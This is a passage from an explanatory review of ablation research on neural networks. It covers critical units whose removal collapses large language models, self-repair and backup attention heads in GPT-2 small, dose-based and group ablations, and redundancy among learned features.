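They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized the average selectivity of the units. The penalty applied to all the hidden units at once, so it also covered any copies of a selective unit. In ResNet18, an image network trained on small ImageNet pictures, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by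 a factor of about 20 with a drop of around 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in both networks.

The penalty could in principle move a network's selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units. But it made even the most selective sums that Leavitt and Morcos could find less selective.

This is strong evidence that image networks can do well without very selective units, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. The training experiment compares networks that each found their own solution in training, while an ablation tests what one trained network relies on. The bed unit could be essential for recognizing bedrooms in one copy of AlexNet even if another network could recognize them without one.

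### Language models that collapse

Some large language models are remarkably fragile to the loss of a few units, although redundancy might be expected to make them especially robust. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of units whose removal would cripple each model. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero, from the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity on a short text had risen at least tenfold.

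Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

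After the ablation, Llama-3.3-70B and two other models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven of Qin and colleagues' tests, which ranged from mathematics to following instructions. Llama answered simple factual questions with strings of backslashes. Removing up to 1,000 random units did far less harm, so most units in these models were individually dispensable, even though a few were critical as a set.

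Any one of these units may still be dispensable. Qin and colleagues removed every combination of the four critical units in two small Llama models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity started at 17.9. Removing any single unit raised it to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9. Removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Ablating one unit at a time would have shown an increase of about 3% at most, so redundancy can hide the importance of even the most critical units in a model.

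Fragility also varies between models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tested two models that describe images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing five units caused a collapse for each of the ten kinds of object tested. InstructBLIP, whose language model also has 7 billion parameters, needed between 1,200 and 10,600 units removed, depending on the object. Part of this gap may come from how the units were ranked, since Lu and colleagues used activation size in LLaVA but both activation size and gradients in InstructBLIP. A different ranking might find a smaller critical set.

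In a few models, removing a single weight does severe damage. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that removing previously identified "super weights" cripples two OLMo models. But removing the largest weights in some other models had no effect, so size alone doesn't identify critical weights.

### Why a collapse reveals little about what a unit represents

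Gemma's perplexity after the ablation was too high to be explained by lost information alone. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly, with no information about the text, would give a perplexity of about 256,000. Losing all information would therefore raise perplexity by at most four or five orders of magnitude, but it rose by nearly 21 orders of magnitude. The ablated model was confidently wrong, so most of the increase came from later layers processing their input incorrectly.

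Removing an activation can severely damage a model's performance even when the activation carries almost no information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes activations that are enormous but hardly change from one input to the next. Setting them to zero wrecked the models' performance, while setting them to their average values made almost no difference. These activations work like the constant b in the formula for a unit. A probe would find almost nothing about the input in them, but the later layers rely on them. Practically all the damage from zeroing them therefore comes from the fixed weights rather than from lost information.

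This explanation may not apply to every model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the original conclusions were based mainly on two LLaMA2 models, and extends the tests to other architectures.

The critical units that Qin and colleagues found could be related to these massive activations. Most belong to the last step of an MLP, which converts its hidden activations into its output, and *House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the MLP's intermediate values. The search also ranked units by the absolute size of the change in their activations, which favours units with large activations. Except with very short texts, it found the same critical units whatever the text's subject or language, as you would expect if these units supply a nearly constant value.

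Qin and colleagues argue that the critical units aren't merely numerical outliers, because the collapse was almost identical when they ran the models at higher precision. That result makes rounding errors an unlikely cause, but removing a large constant would do the same damage at any precision. Setting the units to their mean activations would be a more informative test.

Even if these units do carry information about the input, a total collapse doesn't show what that information is. Many transistors in Jonas and Kording's simulated chip were needed for all three video games, but that doesn't mean each of them represents video games. To learn what a unit represents, researchers need damage that affects some inputs and spares others. Removing AlexNet's bed unit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the damage was concentrated in bedrooms and youth hostels, which revealed far more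 about that unit than the collapse of a 72-billion-parameter model revealed about the three units whose removal caused it.

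## Compensation after ablation in language models

An ablation does not change the weights of later layers, but it changes their input and therefore their activations. In language models, these changes often preserve part of the behaviour that the ablation would otherwise remove, an effect called *self-repair*. Like redundancy, self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. But some self-repair does not involve spare copies, and two papers from 2026 disagree about how much self-repair involves components switching on.

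### Choosing between two names

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification, and one model, GPT-2 small. The example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small completes about 80% of such sentences correctly.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The most important for self-repair are the *name movers*. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend to the name that has appeared only once and raise its score as the next word. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, did more of the same job. They also found *negative name movers*, which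 lower the right name's score.

Each attention head and MLP in a transformer adds its output to a running sum. The model's last step turns that sum into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate a component's *direct effect*, which is how much its output moves a logit if nothing else changes. An ordinary ablation measures the *total effect*, which also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later components.

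### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer usually did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would, even though later layers may depend on it too. They ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

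They also found a second response. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading token, but they lowered it less after the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted that token. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their shares depended on depth. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs rather than from other attention heads.

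Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, one attention head at a time. In Pythia-1B, they measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair partly offset the ablation of many heads in the later layers, but ablating them still did noticeable damage. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

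One of the causes they identified is normalisation. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the running sum by its overall size. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit and everything else contributes 4. If removing the head shrinks the sum by 10%, dividing by the smaller size raises the 4 to about 4.4. The logit falls by about 0.6 instead of 1, although no other component has changed its output.

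### Removing the backups as well

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (July 2026) measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed from GPT-2 small. They used the margin between the logits of the right and the wrong name, which averaged 2.57 in the intact model, making "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". Removing the three main name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, although their direct contribution was almost as large as the whole margin.

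| | Direct contribution, intact model | After removing the name movers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads don't add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.)

Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups, whose contribution tripled, rising by 1.11. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17. Together, those heads had counted against the right name, and they no longer did once the name movers were removed. The backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation, even in the best-known example of backups.

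Removing the eight backups but not the name movers lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head on its own (0.67). About half of the margin remained, and the model still chose the right name 71% of the time.

Gong and colleagues set heads to zero by default. As in the ten-unit example, zeroing several units at once can do extra damage just by shifting the input to later layers. That probably doesn't explain this result, because when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads, the individual effects roughly added up.

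They also tested whether the backups' response matters by holding the backups at their original outputs after removing the name movers. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

### Why an intact network can hide a backup

A backup could be even harder to find than these. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the network is intact.

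The proof constructs an example. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it has been removed. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1. The margin is

M = q + (1 − q)b

While the main component is present, q = 1, so M = 1 whatever the value of b. Setting b to zero or nudging it slightly doesn't change M. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based only on these three is the same for both.

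If you remove the main component, the formula becomes M = b. Ablating the backup now lowers the margin from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still doesn't change it.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that language models contain perfectly dormant backups. The backups in GPT-2 small aren't perfectly dormant, since they already contribute 0.57. The proof also covers only scores based on one component at a time, so comparing components with each other might still reveal a backup.

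### Scoring components before and after

Gong and colleagues look for backup components by measuring how much more a component matters once the main components are ablated. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, has three steps.

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the model's predictions change, across all possible next tokens.
2. Remove the main components. Ablate the candidate again and measure how much the predictions change from this new starting point.
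3. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

A component scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both cases, and above zero if it is a backup. Testing all 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs through a set of prompts and requires no training.

The score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best standard method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring importance only after removing the name movers, without subtracting, reached 0.758. However, only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups.

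The test may favour the method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list, using only what heads attend to and write in the intact model. The score did even better on this list (0.983), while ordinary single ablation did slightly worse than chance (0.444).

However, some measurements of the intact model can find the backups in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers reached 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the right name reached 0.96. The first requires knowing which heads are the main ones, as conditional co-ablation does, and the second requires knowing what the main heads do. The methods that missed the backups were mainly those that measure how much each head matters by itself.

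It's also unclear how well the method works elsewhere. Gong and colleagues tested it on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, including some that continue repeated sequences. The score agreed with a direct measure of each head's contribution to repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue instead that the components that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, rather than switching on afterward. Earlier studies couldn't distinguish these explanations because a complete ablation shows only one point on the curve relating ablation strength to response.

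They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one fact. In each model, they found a *core* of one or two MLP units that contributed strongly to the answer. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the paired statement reduced the margin between "true" and "false" by 53% to 57%.

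The core accounts for just over a quarter of the possible change in the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as carrying more than half of the effect, but their scale runs to 200%, because swapping every activation would turn one statement into the other and completely reverse the verdict. A quarter is still a lot for one or two units among hundreds of thousands, and is good evidence that some information is concentrated in particular units.

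To vary the strength of the intervention, they set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is halfway between its values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the partner minus its normal value. The number λ is the *dose*. At λ = 1 the activation is normal, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Replacing the activation with the mean, 2, gives a dose of 0 for both. Resampling from the pair gives either 1 or −1. Setting the activation to zero gives −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one, which amounts to a strong signal that both statements are false.

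The usual kinds of ablation therefore apply different doses, often without the researcher knowing. Even mean ablation can miss the neutral point for a particular pair. When Ahmad and colleagues measured mean ablation of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads on this scale, the typical dose was close to 0, but for one head the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of pairs.

### Units that already push back

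Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict at different doses. (They also tested some fixed combinations of units, but most of what they tested were single MLP units.) They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here γ measures how the contribution depends on the core's signal, and "own" is the contribution that remains without this signal. A unit passes the signal on if γ is positive and works against it if γ is negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a *counterweight*.

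In one Mistral unit, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the unit contributes −0.79, so it pushes against the right verdict. Removing the core's signal makes λ zero and raises the unit's contribution by 0.40, to −0.39. This rise would look like compensation in an ordinary ablation study, but the unit still pushes against the right verdict, only less strongly.

Of the 81 units and combinations that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected candidates whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true" and "fake". Despite their negative slopes, a few counterweights supported the right verdict overall in the intact model, because information from other sources outweighed their opposition to the core.

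The straight line is only an approximation. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range, but a curve predicted them better. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. There was no sign of a threshold at which units suddenly switched on.

The weights are further evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions later units read. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match couldn't predict whether a unit would help or oppose the core.

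They also tested two of GPT-2 small's name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. This fits the large shift among the 133 other heads in the experiment by Gong and colleagues.

The two studies disagree about the sixth head in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in it. Their methods could explain the difference. Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues swapped the activations of two and measured total effects.

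Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because deleting an activation shrinks the running sum, but swapping it doesn't necessarily do so. Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed while ablating heads in GPT-2 small, and the backups' scores still grew about 80% as much as when it could change. Normalisation therefore seems to be a minor cause of compensation in both Ahmad's and Gong's studies.

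### Copies, backups and opposition

A partial ablation can help distinguish the possible mechanisms. Suppose the intact margin is 4 and comes from a main unit and one other unit. The table shows what happens as the main unit's output falls to half and then to zero.

| The other unit is | Main unit's contribution | Other unit's contribution | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An always-active copy | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 3, 2 |
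| A backup with a threshold | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| A backup that grows steadily | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| A counterweight | 6, 3, 0 | −2, −1, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |

An always-active copy, like either unit in the singular-or-plural example, doesn't compensate, because its contribution never changes. With a backup that has a threshold, a partial ablation would do more damage than a complete one.

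Gong and colleagues partially ablated the name movers by scaling down their outputs in steps of a quarter. At each step, they measured the additional damage from ablating a backup.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Additional damage from ablating a backup |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

"Dormant" is a misleading description of these heads, because they already support the right name in the intact model, and their support grows at an almost perfectly steady rate as the name movers weaken. They are partly active copies and partly backups.

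Ahmad and colleagues' law can't be used to tell whether such a head is a backup or a counterweight, because the same line can describe both. If own is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, the head contributes zero in the intact model and 0.4 when the main signal is gone. You could call it a backup that gradually becomes active, or a component whose own support for the answer normally cancels its opposition to the main signal. The sign of the contribution in the intact model is more informative. It was negative for the Mistral unit and positive for GPT-2 small's backups combined.

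The evidence is therefore against sudden switching in the cases researchers have measured, but not against backups in general. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component could have almost no effect in an intact model and become active only after an ablation, and their results don't rule this out in other tasks.

These mechanisms also differ in whether they involve redundancy. Active copies clearly do, and a backup does if it already holds the information before the ablation. The backups in GPT-2 small probably do, since they give an average of 19% of their attention to the right name, compared with 3% for other heads. A backup that obtained the information only after the ablation wouldn't make the intact network more redundant, but it would still protect the behaviour.

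A counterweight is harder to classify. Its activation depends on the main unit's signal, so a probe might read the verdict from either unit, and in that sense the information is redundant. But if the counterweight gets the information only from the main unit, ablating the main unit removes it from both. The counterweight can reduce the damage from an ablation without replacing the lost information.

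This also changes how to interpret a small ablation effect. In the counterweight example, the main unit contributes 6, but removing it reduces the total by only 4. The ablation correctly measures the network's loss, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the main unit contributes only 4 or that the other unit took over its job. With a backup that grows steadily, removing the main unit has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the intact network doesn't use it.

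### Whether training increases compensation

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain GPT-2 small's backups. This is plausible, since dropout made Gutknecht and colleagues' digit classifiers much less vulnerable to losing a unit. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

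McGrath and colleagues propose that training updates might occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. It would explain backups better than it would explain counterweights, which reduce a signal even when nothing is broken.

Ahmad and colleagues made the most direct comparison between stages of training. They tested each of their four models before and after instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The main counterweights were present in both versions, so instruction tuning didn't create them. In Qwen and Mistral, the counterweights restored more of the margin in absolute terms after tuning, but a smaller share of what the intervention had destroyed.

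| Model | Share restored before instruction tuning | Share restored afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral | 24–25% | 8–11% |

These results don't show whether compensation grew during pretraining, and nobody seems to have measured that. Researchers could measure it with Pythia's saved checkpoints by applying the same doses to a core unit at each checkpoint and seeing whether the later units' slopes become more negative as the model learns. They would also need to track how much each unit contributes without intervention, since a steeper slope could come from either a stronger counterweight or a better backup.

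## Testing groups of units instead of single units

Ablating several units together can reveal redundancy that single ablations miss. However, there are far too many possible groups to test them all, and the values used to replace the units' activations can make the results misleading, just as they can when ablating a single unit.

### Two copies

Suppose units A and B are perfect copies of each other, and the network answers correctly as long as it has at least one of them. Its performance score is 1 with either or both units and 0 with neither. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the score, as in the singular-or-plural example, but removing both lowers it by 1.

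The *interaction* between two units is the damage from removing both minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For the copies, it is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If the network needed both units, removing either unit or both would cause damage of 1, so the interaction would be 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among everyone who contributed. Imagine adding the units to the network in a random order and crediting each with the improvement when it joins. If A comes first, A gets 1 and B gets 0. If B comes first, it's the other way round. On average, each copy gets one half. For N units, the value of unit i is

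φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other units, |S| is the number of units in S, and v is the network's performance with only the units in that set. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, interchangeable units always get equal shares, and a unit that never makes a difference gets zero.

Shapley values therefore give credit to copies, which get none when units are ablated one at a time. But they can't distinguish two copies from two units that work only as a pair, because each unit gets one half in both cases. Credit is also split among all the copies, so each of 100 copies gets only 0.01 and could rank below a unit that does very little.

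Restoring units separates these cases better. Researchers run the network on an input corrupted enough to change its answer, and set one unit's activation to the value it had on the original input.

| Pair of units | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Gain from restoring one | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
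| Contributions add up | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removal finds AND gates but only parts of OR gates, while restoration finds OR gates but not complete AND gates. Using both methods distinguishes all three gates without testing every combination.

The two tests can disagree badly in real models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads by removal and by restoration on the task of choosing between two names. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation was as low as 0.15. In GPT-2 small, removal underestimated the importance of the backup name movers, while restoration assigned almost no importance to heads that matter only when other heads are active. Using either test alone would therefore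 have missed important heads.

### How many groups there are

A set of n units has 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but the 10,240 units in one Gemma layer have a number of subsets more than 3,000 digits long.

Testing only pairs would take about 52 million ablations for that layer, and it could still miss redundancy. If a unit has three copies, removing any two leaves one, so every single and pairwise ablation shows zero damage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the single effects plus a separate interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset within it. These terms can be positive or negative, so a larger ablation can do less damage. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads lowered the margin between the two names by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 heads in the known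 circuit lowered it by 4.7, probably because some of the other heads normally reduce the margin.

Researchers can reduce the work by sampling. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) describes estimating Shapley values from random orderings of the units, which gives the right answer on average. To find only the most important units, researchers can stop measuring those that are clearly in or out of the top group, which makes the search almost ten times faster. Random orderings handle copies well because one copy gets the full credit in each ordering. But each ordering includes many runs with most of the network missing. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) notes that performance then falls towards zero, so researchers learn little from many of these runs.

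*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead removes random subsets of the parts of a prompt or model. It fits decision trees that predict the model's output from which parts were removed, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because important interactions among many parts of a language model or its prompt usually contain smaller ones that also matter. The method needs about a tenth as many model runs as an earlier one, which took about 20,000 for 100 inputs. Most of the paper's tests removed words from a prompt, but it also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, where it pruned more heads than a method that ignored interactions.

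Removing random subsets of units is a poor way to find highly redundant groups, however. If each unit has a 50% chance of being removed, all ten members of a group of copies will be missing in only 1 of 1,024 runs on average. In the other runs at least one copy remains, so the group will look as if it doesn't matter.

The alternative is to choose a few plausible groups first and test those thoroughly. The difficulty then lies in choosing the groups.

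### Neuron communities in Llama

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov and colleagues searched for such groups among the MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do.

1. They ran the model on ten million text prompts. For each prompt, they estimated how much each unit affected the most likely next token by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would change the prediction. They kept the top five units in each layer.
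2. They linked two units if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
3. An algorithm divided the resulting network of links into tightly connected groups, or *communities*, of up to 128 units. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and set aside 17 "always on" units that mattered for a large share of prompts.
4. They tested the communities on another ten million prompts.

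A community had to pass three tests, run on all of its layers or only some of them. Setting its units to zero had to change the prediction substantially (necessity). Setting every other MLP unit in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, had to leave the prediction almost unchanged (sufficiency). Setting both the community and those other units to zero had to change the prediction, because otherwise the sufficiency result would be little evidence that the community mattered.

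They measured changes with the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation, which is 0 if nothing changes. If a model is certain of the next token, cutting that token's probability to 50% gives a divergence of 0.69, and cutting it to 1% gives 4.6. The threshold for necessity was 0.7, and the limit for sufficiency was 0.2.

One community has six units, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these six units from the model gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random units usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only the six units and four always-on units, out of the 86,016 MLP units in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

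Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six units on 100 prompts for which the community had passed the tests. They had already removed all the other MLP units in the six layers except the four always-on ones.

| Units removed from the six | Average divergence |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
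| All six | 4.56 |

The layer-14 unit produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Single-unit ablation would therefore have missed the most capable unit in the group. Some combinations of units work much better than others, so the units aren't exact copies. Shilov and colleagues call this arrangement "redundant voting".

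Most other units in those layers were already gone, so the table shows how well the six compensate for one another, but not how much the rest of those layers normally compensates for them. The other units can't make up for losing all six, because removing the six from the otherwise intact model did just as much damage.

Other groups are less redundant. In a group of seven units that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one unit in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. As before, other units in those layers had already been removed, so the intact model might be less affected. But no other unit in the group could replace the one removed. A group's passing the necessity test is therefore weak evidence that any particular member is necessary.

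A community passed all three tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of the test prompts, and one community did so across at least 12 layers for 3.3%. In a smaller experiment, real communities covered almost 10% of prompts and communities with shuffled members covered about 3%, so the search finds real structure. But the communities explain only part of the computation on a minority of prompts. The method covers only the last token of each prompt, and some behaviours may not depend on small groups.

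The search may also miss the most redundant groups. If either of two copies is enough, a small change to one has no effect, so its gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues found that methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a unit, as this search does, can't detect any part of an OR gate. A group of perfect copies might never rank in the top five, even if the model depended on it completely.

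### Every subset of twelve units

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 MLP units. In one experiment, three small language models answered two-step questions. For example, one question about *The Lion King* requires identifying Simba to reach the answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected units with their values from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, such as who the film's main character is. For 28 of 32 two-step questions, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in the example). Replacing the activations of 12 random units in the same way never had this effect.

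Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight units. For 17 of the 28 questions, either of two subsets with no units in common could change the answer alone.

Changing either subset was enough, which is almost the opposite of redundancy. If the subsets were redundant copies, changing only one would do nothing. Simple addition can produce this result, even when the units don't interact. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 3, and changing any one of four units lowers the margin by 2. Changing any two of them is then enough to change the answer, so the four units form two separate pairs that each work. If the margin were 7, all four would be needed.

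The data fit this explanation fairly well. Separate subsets worked for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's initial margin was below 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of units interacted strongly. This doesn't show that copies are rare, because Yavuz had selected units with large single effects or large gradient estimates, and copies would have neither.

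Another experiment shows that testing units in groups doesn't fix the problem of replacement values. Yavuz selected 12 units in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 units their values from questions about other capitals hardly changed anything. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the answer depended on the units being on, not on information they carried about a particular city. The comparison with random units didn't reveal this. Group ablations, like single-unit ablations, should therefore be repeated with values from other inputs.

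The results for "an" haven't had this check, because Shilov and colleagues set units to zero throughout. Some of the large divergences could come from later layers receiving values they don't normally receive.

### Removing directions and subspaces

Researchers can also remove information without deciding which units belong to the group. A probe that reads a whole layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's units, which defines a *direction* in activation space. Removing that direction changes every unit slightly so the weighted sum is always zero. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this for redundant networks. In a small language model, ablating a unit that distinguished function words from content words changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which the paper attributes to redundancy. Removing a direction can remove a feature from all the units that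 carry it at once.

Removing a direction erases the signal only if it is the right direction. Suppose two units carry the same signal y, the second twice as strongly, so their activations are (y, 2y). Removing the direction (1, 2) leaves (0, 0), which erases the signal. But removing (1, 1), which weights the units equally, leaves (−0.5y, 0.5y), and a new probe can still recover y perfectly.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether information remained after ablation by removing the direction a probe had found and then training a new probe. The new probe recovered the original accuracy almost everywhere. In one case, accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after it. Because the ablation had barely removed any of the target information, its effect on the model, whether large or small, could not show whether the model needed that information.

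Jiang therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance. The removed directions form a *subspace*. Removing the whole subspace reversed the conclusion for small models that tracked a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of 1s. Removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of their accuracy. In nine of ten combinations of task and model type, removing the whole subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%.

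Because these subspaces averaged between 66 and 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, the test shows that the models need the information but hardly narrows down where it is. On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing 100 random dimensions also did severe damage, so a fair comparison had to use smaller subspaces. In two larger models with 768 dimensions per layer, removing 256 often left some of the information readable. Even if a linear probe could no longer find the property, a nonlinear one might.

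Some subspaces are much smaller and more specific. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a subspace in which a language model represents the number of characters on the current line. Removing it had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and changing six dimensions was enough to alter where the model broke lines. Such specific effects are far better evidence of what the subspace does than a general loss of accuracy would be.

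### Redundancy among learned features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a dictionary of thousands. Each active feature adds its own direction to the sum. Researchers can then study these features in place of the layer's units. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one, so there would be no redundancy and ablating a feature would remove its concept.

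In practice, sparse autoencoders still contain redundant features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 of them and counted two features as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the quarter of features that made up the largest share of the activations had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average feature. These are also the features that researchers are most likely to study.

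Some of these near-duplicates are active in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, one feature was active for "the" and another for possessives. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either feature's direction changed the model's predictions in similar ways.

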